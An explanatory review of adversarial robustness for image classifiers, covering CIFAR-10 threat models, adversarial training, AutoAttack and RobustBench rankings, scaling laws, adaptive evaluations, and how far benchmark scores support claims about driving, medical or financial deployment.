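# Robust image classifiers in driving, medicine and finance: what CIFAR-10 results show and what evidence deployment would need

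## What does a CIFAR-10 robustness score measure, and what is claimed from it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure tunes on labelled pictures. Researchers compare classifiers by running them on shared collections of images. One of the most familiar is CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs measuring 32 by 32 pixels. Each photograph belongs to one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers and returns one of the ten classes.

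On RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers, a network with standard training correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. This share is called clean accuracy. The same network's accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker may adjust the pixels slightly. The attacker's images are adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model get them wrong. To a person, the altered images usually look like the originals.

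This weakness looks alarming if a car uses a neural network to read road signs, or a hospital uses one to read scans. Many papers now propose classifiers that are harder to fool, and many of them report results on CIFAR-10. Some also say the work will help secure autonomous driving, medical imaging or finance. Whether a benchmark result can support such a statement depends first on what the benchmark measures.

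### The budget

A robustness test must limit how much an attacker can change an image, because an attacker with no limit could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The test therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources an attack requires. On CIFAR-10, the central part of the threat model is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change to an input that the test allows. Researchers most often measure the change by its ℓ∞ norm ("L-infinity"), which is the largest change to any single input value. If one of an image's 3,072 values changes by 5 and all the others change by 2, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 5.

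The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8, or about 3.1% of the range. A red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

Each change is small, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, and small changes in well-chosen directions add up. The straight-line (ℓ2) length of the combined change can reach ε times the square root of the number of input values (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*). For CIFAR-10 that is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. RobustBench also keeps a ranking for attacks with an ℓ2 budget, where the limit is only 0.5.

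*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the ranking, explains that researchers chose these limits so that the correct label should stay the same for every image within them. But many larger changes also leave the label the same. A black sticker on a white surface changes the pixel values beneath it by up to 255 steps, about 32 times the limit, even if it covers only one corner of the picture.

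### Adversarial training, step by step

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from images that an attack has altered during training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, state it as a maximisation inside a minimisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

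Here $x$ is an image, as a list of 3,072 values, and $y$ is its correct label. Pairs of images and labels come from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. The classifier $f$ has parameters $\theta$. The attacker adds the perturbation $\delta$, also a list of 3,072 values, to the image. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

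In the inner maximisation, an attacker finds the permitted change to each image that increases the model's loss the most. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses model parameters that keep the average of these worst-case losses low.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so training relies on an approximation called projected gradient descent (PGD). In the version that Bartoldson and colleagues use, it goes like this:

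1. Start from a random perturbation inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, that is, how the loss would change if each of the 3,072 values moved a little.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever the total change to a value now exceeds 8/255, set it back to 8/255. This is the projection.
5. Return to the gradient computation, until ten steps are complete, and train the model on the result.

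If a colour value starts at a random offset of +3, in units of 1/255, and the gradient stays positive, the offset goes to 5, 7 and then 9, and the projection returns it to 8. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, and the permitted range from −8 to +8 is only 16 wide, so each value can cross the whole range.

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each round of training with the ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes less because it uses a single step, but training against single-step attacks can lead to catastrophic overfitting. Mehouachi and Jabari study this failure, in which a model still resists single-step attacks but its accuracy collapses against attacks with many steps. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the collapse appeared under ℓ∞ training at 8/255 when they tested the model with a 50-step PGD attack. Testing with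 FGSM alone would have made the model look robust.

### From attacks to a ranking

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget. Croce and colleagues point out that computing this share exactly is intractable in general, so papers report the share that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack. The reported number is an upper bound on the ideal one, because an attack may fail on an image even though a harmful perturbation exists. A weak attack therefore inflates the score. Certified robustness gives a lower bound, based on a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated set alters the prediction. Croce and colleagues note that such guarantees often underestimate a model's robustness by a wide margin.

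Researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to guard against inflated robustness scores. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on the gaps between the scores for the different classes. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that leads to a chosen wrong class. These three are white-box attacks, which means that they require knowledge of the model's parameters. The fourth, Square Attack, works without the parameters. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Users don't have to tune any settings, which removes one common way of making an attack look weak.

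RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use random components, or solve an optimisation problem for each image they process. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences mostly obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust. The maintainers repeat the evaluation themselves, flag entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable, and invite outsiders to try adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test.

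RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any of these evaluations has produced. In a copy of the table from April 2026, one model had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but ranked second, because an adaptive evaluation had lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, below the top model's 73.71%.

RobustBench lists the network trained in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) with a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Out of 100 test images, the network misclassifies about 13 without any attack and another 43 under AutoAttack, and it classifies the remaining 44 correctly. Both ordinary mistakes and successful attacks therefore lower robust accuracy. AutoAttack succeeded on about half of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack.

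### What the test holds fixed

The attacker in this test has digital access, so he can set the exact pixel values that enter the classifier, with no lens, weather or change of viewing angle in between. A physical attack changes objects or signals in the world, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. A physical attacker has far less control over individual pixels, but he also has no reason to keep his changes within 8/255.

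The benchmark assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model completely. This makes it harsher than many real situations, where an outsider may not know the target model's parameters and may have to build the attack on a substitute model. Such a transfer attack may well fail where a white-box attack would succeed. But the benchmark is more lenient in another way, because it forbids most of the changes an attacker could make with paint or tape.

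The test also scores each image separately. The attack computes a new perturbation for each still photograph, and the classifier answers once, with no later video frame, second sensor or human reader to correct it.

Finally, the standard ranking counts all errors equally, so mistaking a truck for an automobile counts as much as mistaking it for a bird. In most applications, though, some mistakes matter far more than others. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with unequal weights for different errors, in one case giving a vehicle-to-animal error ten times the weight of a confusion between two vehicles.

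### What researchers claim

The link to applications goes back at least to Madry and colleagues, who open their paper by noting that classifiers are moving into security-critical systems, such as vision for autonomous cars. They claim only that robustness against a well-defined class of attackers is "an important stepping stone towards fully resistant deep learning models".

Some later papers make broader statements. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) copied two features of primate vision, the retina's uneven sampling and the processing of an image at several scales. Their broader impact statement lists possible benefits of robust models in general, including "autonomous vehicles immune to misleading by malicious agents" and "better trust in medical imaging applications". They also acknowledge there that every defence proposed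 so far had eventually proved vulnerable. Their experiments do not support the word "immune" either. The two mechanisms helped against small perturbations, up to about ε = 0.02 (5/255), but on CIFAR-10 the models using them did worse than an adversarially trained one and fell to roughly 0% accuracy at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255).

*Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) is motivated by the danger of stickers that make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Its broader-impact statement concludes from this danger that the field must measure and increase robustness, and adds that "our work goes towards this goal" by offering a better measure. That is a fair claim about research progress, but a better measure for classifiers is still several steps away from preventing a physical attack on a vehicle.

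More recent papers tend to word their claims cautiously. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, developed a way to update a model when new kinds of attack appear, and tested it on CIFAR-10 and two other image sets. They write that the framework "can be useful for safety in practical, high-risk applications", such as autonomous vehicles, content moderation and face authentication, and describe it as providing "first steps". This caution is justified, because after updates for four kinds of attack, one of their CIFAR-10 models classified 87.62% of unaltered images correctly, but only 34.92% when each image was subjected to the most damaging of the four.

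Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, make even more cautious claims. They built networks that respond predictably when an image is rotated or resized. On the conference's checklist, they marked the question about social impact as not applicable. They wrote that robust models "may have potential real-world applications" in areas such as medical science and autonomous vehicles, but that the paper does not directly address the impact of those applications. They list the use of small datasets and common types of attack among the paper's limitations.

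Mehouachi and Jabari do name all three fields together, calling adversarial examples a significant risk in "autonomous vehicles, healthcare, and finance". They do not say that they have removed this risk. Their impact statement comes closer to promising that, describing the method as straightforward to adopt and as providing "immediate applications for enhancing model security" wherever robustness is essential. The experiments support the narrower claim that the method trains classifiers with less computation, avoids catastrophic overfitting and performs competitively on standard benchmarks.

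Nearly every passage quoted here says only that the work may help one day, which is a much weaker claim than that it makes an application secure. None of these papers says that a particular car, scanner or trading model is safe because of a CIFAR-10 score. But a reader can mistake the weaker claim for the stronger one, especially when an abstract opens with self-driving cars and ends with a percentage. It is hard to say how often papers encourage this mistake, because nobody seems to have published a count. Croce and colleagues put the literature on adversarial examples at more than 3,000 papers by 2020, and a handful of impact statements cannot show what is common in it.

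### From the benchmark to a deployed system

To get from "this model has a high robust accuracy on CIFAR-10" to "this model makes the application secure", one needs at least four premises:

1. The score is reliable. No better attack within the same budget would lower it much.
2. The robustness carries over to the images, tasks and kinds of change that the application will meet.
3. The attacker in the test is the right one, close enough to the attacker whom the application has to fear.
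4. The model's error causes the harm, so that fewer errors under attack mean less harm.

The strong claim requires all four premises to be true of the system in question. The weak claim requires only that further work could plausibly make them true, which makes it easy to assert and hard to refute. Experiments on CIFAR-10 can test whether the score is reliable, but they cannot settle the other three premises, however high the score, because those premises concern things the benchmark leaves out.

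These scores may be unreliable because each is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. Catastrophic overfitting shows that a weak attack can greatly overstate robustness, and the model whose score fell two points under an adaptive evaluation shows that AutoAttack can also overstate it somewhat.

It is a large assumption that a CIFAR-10 robustness score carries over even to another collection of photographs. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, while ImageNet's larger photographs have about 150,000, according to Mehouachi and Jabari. RobustBench also halves the budget ε, from 8/255 for CIFAR-10 to 4/255 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 budget is 3.1% of the colour scale, and a series of prices has no such scale, so it isn't clear what the budget would refer to in financial data.

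Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small ℓp perturbations, which include ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, as "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness". Whether it is even necessary depends on the application. If nobody can alter the digital image between the camera and the classifier, a model that fails at 8/255 might still be hard to attack in practice.

The premise about harm is the furthest from anything in the benchmark. A classifier is normally one component among many, and an attack matters to a passenger or a patient when it changes what the whole product does, which is called system-level success. A car that misreads a sign in one video frame may read it correctly in the next, and once the car brakes or turns, its camera records a different scene. Measuring such effects requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions affect what it senses next. The CIFAR-10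 test ends when the classifier gives its answer, so a wrong answer that would lead to a collision gets the same score as one that the rest of the car would ignore.

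## How secure are the best classifiers on CIFAR-10 itself?

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in that comparison, published in July 2026, correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Bunzel used only AutoAttack scores, but the same model's accuracy fell to 73.10% under an adaptive evaluation. RobustBench therefore ranks a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

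The best CIFAR-10 classifiers still misclassify about one test image in four under attack. The top-ranked network misclassifies 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. It gets 632 wrong with no attacker present, and AutoAttack causes it to misclassify another 1,997, more than a fifth of those it had classified correctly.

Progress was fast at first and then slowed. The network that Madry and colleagues trained in 2017 scores 44.04%. In late 2020, the top score in an early snapshot of the ranking on RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* was 65.87%. The record reached 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. The April 2026 copy of the ranking contains no model from after 2024, and Bunzel found none in July either.

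In the June 2026 preprint *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) reports a higher robust accuracy, 76.4%, and a clean accuracy of 91.9%. Wang replaced the last layer of Bartoldson's network with one that measures how far an image's features lie from typical features of each class. But Wang's purpose-built attack protocol used a quarter of the test images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks. The unmodified network scored 74.1% under this protocol, slightly above its RobustBench score, so the 76.4% isn't comparable with the ranking.

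### What robustness costs on ordinary images

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy without an ordinary classifier's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel supplied that comparison using results from Papers with Code, a site that collects published benchmark scores. The 98 robust models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking have a mean clean accuracy of 87.49%, which is 12.01 percentage points below the best ordinary model's 99.50%.

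Some of that difference comes from better network designs and has nothing to do with adversarial training. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture, which was possible for 96 of the 98. The mean gap was then 7.59 points. Only 41 of these pairs had exactly the same architecture, but among those 41 the gap was much the same, at 7.92 points. (These figures come from Bunzel's tables. The captions under the charts give different ranges, including a top robust accuracy of 64%, and cannot be right.)

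The averages include many old and small networks, and the best robust models now lose less clean accuracy. The ten most robust models score on average 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. Bartoldson's network is only 1.1 points behind the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison, which scores 94.78%. But this comparison favors Bartoldson's network, which is much larger and learned from 300 million extra synthetic images.

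Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that an attacker alters a share $p$ of the images that a system receives, and that an ordinary classifier gets all of those wrong, as the one on RobustBench does. The robust network then makes fewer mistakes overall only if

$$93.68\,(1-p) + 73.71\,p \;>\; 99.50\,(1-p),$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 7.3%. If the alternative is the ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy, the threshold falls to about 1.5%. This calculation counts all errors equally. An attacker will presumably choose the images where a mistake does most harm, so a robust model could be worth having at much lower rates of attack. But a developer who expects almost no attacks would be buying extra everyday errors for very little.

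### Would more computing power close the gap?

Two studies tried to predict how far the existing methods could go by fitting scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 models. They varied the size of the network, the number of attack steps during training and the training loss, and trained some of the models with a million synthetic images. They then took the best robust accuracy at each level of computation and fitted a power law:

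$$\text{accuracy} = C \times (\text{FLOPs})^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.01.$$

FLOPs here are floating-point operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications, and $C$ is a constant. With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023, so a model at 60% would rise to about 61.4%.

Their best model reached 60.14%. Taken literally, the power law implies that a score of 73.71% would need hundreds of millions of times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues reached that score the following year with a far smaller increase, using far more synthetic images and better ones. The law described what happens when researchers use more computation with the same methods, and it stopped being a good guide once the methods changed.

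Bartoldson and colleagues included the training data in their own scaling law. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic CIFAR-10 images from seven versions of image-generating programs. These versions ranged from poor to very good at imitating the real photographs, and each training set held between 5 million and 100 million images. For synthetic images as good as real ones, one of their formulas for the loss under attack is

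$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The researchers estimate the other quantities from the training runs. A larger network shrinks the first term, and more data shrinks the second. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. In the full formula, worse synthetic images raise both $B$ and $E$.

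The formula worked well near the range where they had fitted it, predicting the losses on two sets of synthetic images not used in the fitting. It also indicated that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. The team trained a network less than a third of that size with the same budget, and it scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older network. Their record of 73.71% came from a larger training run based on the same principles.

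Extrapolated far beyond that range, the formula implies that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time would need roughly 3,000 years to do this much computation. Their record-setting run used a little over $10^{21}$ FLOPs.

The estimate of $10^{30}$ FLOPs is much less certain than the prediction that returns diminish. Based on the constants in the paper, the largest runs used to fit the curve took about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, so the estimate extends the curve by more than nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes today's training methods and architectures, and the 2023 power law shows how quickly such an assumption can fail. Bartoldson and colleagues accept this and conclude that progress needs better algorithms as well as more computing power.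 More than two years later, though, nobody has added a better algorithm to the RobustBench table.

Debenedetti and colleagues also reimplemented a published training recipe with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58%, but got 59.92% even after carefully checking their code and settings. They concede that an exact reproduction may be possible, but the gap of more than three and a half points is larger than most yearly gains at the top of the ranking. A RobustBench score applies to one particular trained network, so a company that trains its own from the description in the paper can't assume that it will get the same score.

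### The human ceiling

A plateau near 90% could be an artefact of the formula, or some of the attacked images could be impossible to classify correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the second explanation on the 2,629 images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people later classified the original versions too.

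The people did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals. If they had classified all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. On the same assumption, GPT-4's average would be 85.31%.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers recognised the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. Some no longer showed a clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had in effect turned the original object into a different animal or vehicle.

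This undermines the benchmark's assumption that a budget of 8/255 is too small to change the correct label. The attack usually adds faint noise when used against ordinary networks, but against a very robust network, it seems that it often has to change what the picture shows. If the network then answers "cat" for an image that people also see as a cat, it makes little sense to count that as a failure of robustness.

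The study is small, and its subjects were members of the team that proposed the explanation. Assuming that people would get the other 7,371 images right also makes the human figure optimistic. Even so, excluding invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy only modestly, from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimated human average rises to 96.46%. The best network therefore still fails on about one in five of the images that people can recognise.

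### Why the true figure may be lower

All these percentages are upper bounds, and the reason is easiest to see in symbols. Let $f$ be the classifier and $(x_i, y_i)$ the $i$-th of $n$ test images with its correct label. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]}_{\text{true robust accuracy}} \;\;\le\;\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_{a,i})=y_i\big]}_{\text{measured robust accuracy}}$$

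The left side requires the classifier to be right for every permitted perturbation $\delta$, while the right side requires this only for the perturbations $\delta_{a,i}$ that the attacks in a set $\mathcal{A}$ found. Even if colours can change only in whole-number steps, each of an image's 3,072 colour entries can take up to 17 values. This allows up to $17^{3072}$ perturbations, and an attack tests a tiny fraction of them. Adding another attack to the set can lower the measured score but never raise it.

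Occasionally a mathematical guarantee limits how far an attack-based score can overstate a model's robust accuracy. RobustBench lists one small network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. But that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The leading models have no such guarantee, so the only way to find out whether their scores are too high is to test them with stronger attacks.

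The best known accuracy, by which RobustBench ranks its models, differs from the AutoAttack score for 16 of the 98 robust models. In 12 of those cases the difference is less than half a point. The other four are much larger:

| Defence | Under AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the 2024 record network | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, added to the 2023 record network | 72.08% | 68.94% |
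| Network with a differential-equation block (2021) | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all network (2020) | 18.50% | 7.40% |

All four have an unusual component that interferes with how standard attacks search. *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024) introduced the component used in the first two rows. It adds an operator to the internal layers of a network that has already been adversarially trained. When an internal value is close to its average, the operator replaces it with the average, which removes small variations, including many that an attacker causes. But where small variations have no effect on the output, the gradient is zero, so an attack that follows gradients has no direction to follow.

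To get around this, the evaluators calculated gradients with a smooth substitute for the operator but still tested the real network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this approach in a 2018 paper on defences that hide their gradients without becoming robust. After the change, both MeanSparse models scored lower than the networks they were built on, which have 73.71% and 71.07%. The MeanSparse model also scored lower on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where RobustBench lists it at 42.25% and the original network at 42.66%. The differential-equation network also scored below its parent, which has 66.56%. These figures are all upper bounds, so they don't prove that the added components do harm, but they remove the evidence that the components helped.

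### Attacks designed for the defence

The MeanSparse evaluation used an adaptive attack. To design one, an attacker first asks why existing attacks fail on a particular model. If there is no harmful perturbation near an image, no attack can succeed. But if existing attacks fail because the gradient is missing or misleading, or because a random component keeps changing the target, the attacker can change the search to get around the obstacle.

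Many defences looked strong only because nobody had tested them properly. The k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest values in each layer, had a robust accuracy of just 18.50% under AutoAttack, and a more persistent search lowered it to 7.40%. A separate adaptive evaluation reduced the robust accuracy of another model with the same mechanism to 0.16%. Four more defences in the RobustBench table failed under AutoAttack alone, with robust accuracy between 0.00% and 1.35%, although they classify between 89% and 94% of unaltered images correctly. Two of those four had appeared at leading conferences.

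Researchers' adaptive attacks on their own defences before publication are not enough to establish security. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke many recent defences whose designers had attempted such evaluations. Designing a good attack takes time and skill, and the people who built a defence have little incentive to spend months breaking it.

Wang is unusually open about the problem. An early version of the 2026 defence seemed robust, but the effect disappeared when Wang prepared the attacks on the ordinary classifier inside it. Wang then added a second component and built the new attack protocol to test the result, which is a more serious effort than only running a standard attack. But the final version still contains a step where a small change can abruptly alter the calculation, and such steps have misled evaluators before. Its gain of 2.3 points is about the size of the larger MeanSparse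 model's drop, so outsiders need to test it.

Even a well-known attack can fail because of the software that runs it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise a comparison of 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They gave each attack the same computing budget and measured how close it came to the best result from all the attacks combined. A score of 100% means an attack matched the combined best at every perturbation size.

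One of the strongest attacks was APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD that AutoAttack uses. On CIFAR-10 it scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues trace such differences to details like the loss function and the number of restarts. A developer using the weaker library could therefore greatly overestimate a model's robustness, even with a respected attack. The score compares an attack with the best one found so far, so a stronger attack could exist even if one scored 100%.

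### What fixed benchmarks have achieved

The maintainers of RobustBench reasonably reply that adaptive evaluations are valuable, but they take a lot of time and nobody can standardise them. If the benchmark excludes kinds of model known to hinder standard attacks, they say, a fixed set of attacks can estimate robustness accurately without special work on each model.

The record mostly supports using a fixed test. It exposed the four defences with almost no robustness, and it needs little enough computation for any research group to run. It also showed robust accuracy rising from 44.04% to 73.71% in about seven years, on the same images and with the same perturbation limit. Before there was a common test, researchers could choose their own attacks, so readers couldn't easily tell whether a high score came from a better defence or a weaker attack. For plain adversarially trained networks, later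 evaluations have rarely changed the scores by more than a tenth of a percentage point. That agreement may partly be because few people have tried, since RobustBench repeats the AutoAttack figure when it has no other.

AutoAttack is less reliable for new kinds of defence at the top of the ranking, where a gain of one or two points sets a record. Two of the top seven models lost more than two points under adaptive attacks. The best adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of about 74%, which is probably close to what a determined attacker would find within the 8/255 budget. A two-point lead over that network under AutoAttack alone is not enough to show that a new kind of defence is better.

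## Does CIFAR-10 robustness carry over to other attacks, images and tasks?

The leading score of about 74% on CIFAR-10 applies to one kind of change, one set of tiny photographs and one task. A real application will usually differ in all three. Researchers have studied other kinds of change in the most detail, by attacking defended models in ways their training did not cover.

### Other attacks

An attacker can move pixels sideways, recolour the scene, add snow or cover part of the image, and such changes can be large in the ℓ∞ norm yet leave the picture recognisable. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Three types limit the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm of the pixel changes (the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes). Two move pixels slightly, one shifts colours, and two alter the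 image in the compressed form that JPEG files use. The last limits the change by a neural network's estimate of how different two images look. None of the 16 models had been trained against all nine types.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the team compared each model with a specialist:

$$\text{score}(h, P) = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of model } h \text{ under attack } P}{\text{accuracy under } P \text{ of a small network trained against } P}$$

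A score of 50 means that the model was right half as often as a network whose developers knew the attack in advance. The best model averaged 67.76 across all the attacks, but when each model was judged by its worst attack, the highest score was 3.30. Because the comparison network can't be right more than 100% of the time, even that model classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

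The worst-case score of 3.30 shows that an attacker who is free to choose the method can do far more damage than the average suggests. It doesn't show that defended models collapse under every mild attack they weren't trained on, because it reflects only the most damaging of 180 attacks, and some of those are very strong. The ℓ∞ attacks, for example, go up to a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one.

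Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. The best score against elastic attacks, which warp the image smoothly, was 38.48. Rotating or tilting the whole image was much easier to resist, so *MultiRobustBench* leaves such changes out of its ranking. Six numbers describe a rotation, shift or stretch of the whole picture, while the strongest pixel-moving attack chooses a separate displacement for each of 1,024 pixels. Anyone can tilt a printed picture by hand, but moving individual pixels requires access to the digital file, so the most damaging attacks in this ranking are not necessarily practical for a physical attacker.

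Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used larger photographs in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, training 48 models on 100 ImageNet classes. They measured how well each model resisted six attacks meant to be unfamiliar: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, JPEG changes, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. Here too, a score of about 100 means that a model does as well as one adversarially trained against the attack being tested. The table shows some of the models trained against ℓ∞ attacks and the best model trained only against ℓ2 attacks.

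| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best budget | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Some robustness clearly transfers. Every ℓ∞-trained model scored at least twice as high as the ordinary model against the six other attacks. Beyond a budget of about 8/255, though, ℓ∞ robustness keeps rising while the score against the other attacks falls. A developer who looked only at ℓ∞ robustness would pick the model trained at 16/255, which does worse against the other attacks than the one trained at 4/255 and makes more everyday mistakes. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice as much computation as ℓ2 training and raised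 the score against the other attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9.

The weather attacks are designed to mislead the network, unlike ordinary bad weather. The snow attack does this by adjusting the brightness and direction of simulated flakes, and the flakes became fainter as the attack improved. Light snow chosen by an attacker did more harm than heavy random snow. A model that copes with snowy photographs may therefore still fail against this attack, and such a failure is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a normal winter day.

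Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in a much expanded later version of the same paper, designed 18 new attacks and selected eight attacks for their main test on ImageNet. They checked with human subjects that the pictures stayed recognisable at the strength they used. With ordinary training, ResNet-50, a widely used network, had an average accuracy of 1.6% under the eight attacks. Adversarial training of the same architecture against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 raised this to 10.0%, and ℓ2 adversarial training raised it to 13.9%. Each kind of adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by at least 20 points.

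Some larger networks did better without any adversarial training. DINOv2, which learned general visual features from unlabelled images, averaged 27.7% accuracy under the eight attacks. A ConvNeXt network trained against ℓ∞ changes averaged 22.3%, although its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack was 58.0%, far above DINOv2's. (The paper's tables give DINOv2's ℓ∞ figure as both 15.3% and 27.7%.) The networks also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show that adversarial training is useless. But it does show that ranking models by ℓ∞ robustness can put them in the wrong order for other attacks.

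Neither team's main test includes a sticker or printed patch. The closest attack is probably one that lays coloured polygons over the image and adjusts their colours and edges. Under it, the ℓ∞-trained ConvNeXt classified 2.5% of images correctly and the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 0.7%, compared with 46.2% for DINOv2. This suggests that ℓ∞ training may not protect against objects stuck onto a scene, though a digital overlay of polygons isn't a physical patch.

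### Adding defences one at a time

A developer could respond by updating the model whenever someone publishes a new attack. The difficulty is that further training on the new attack tends to weaken the defence against the old one. In their 2025 paper on such updates, Dai and colleagues derived a limit on how far a model's performance under two attacks can differ. Let $f(x)$ be the list of scores that the network gives to the classes for image $x$. Let $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$ be the sets of altered images that the two attacks allow, and let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the average losses under them, with $L_1$ the larger. Then, with high probability,

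$$L_1 - L_2 \;\le\; M\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\|f(x')-f(x_i)\|_2 + \max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\|f(x')-f(x_i)\|_2\right) + D.$$

$M$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the scores change, and $D$ is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images $n$ grows. Each maximum is the furthest an attack can move the scores from their values on the unaltered image. If neither attack can move them far, the model must perform about equally well under both.

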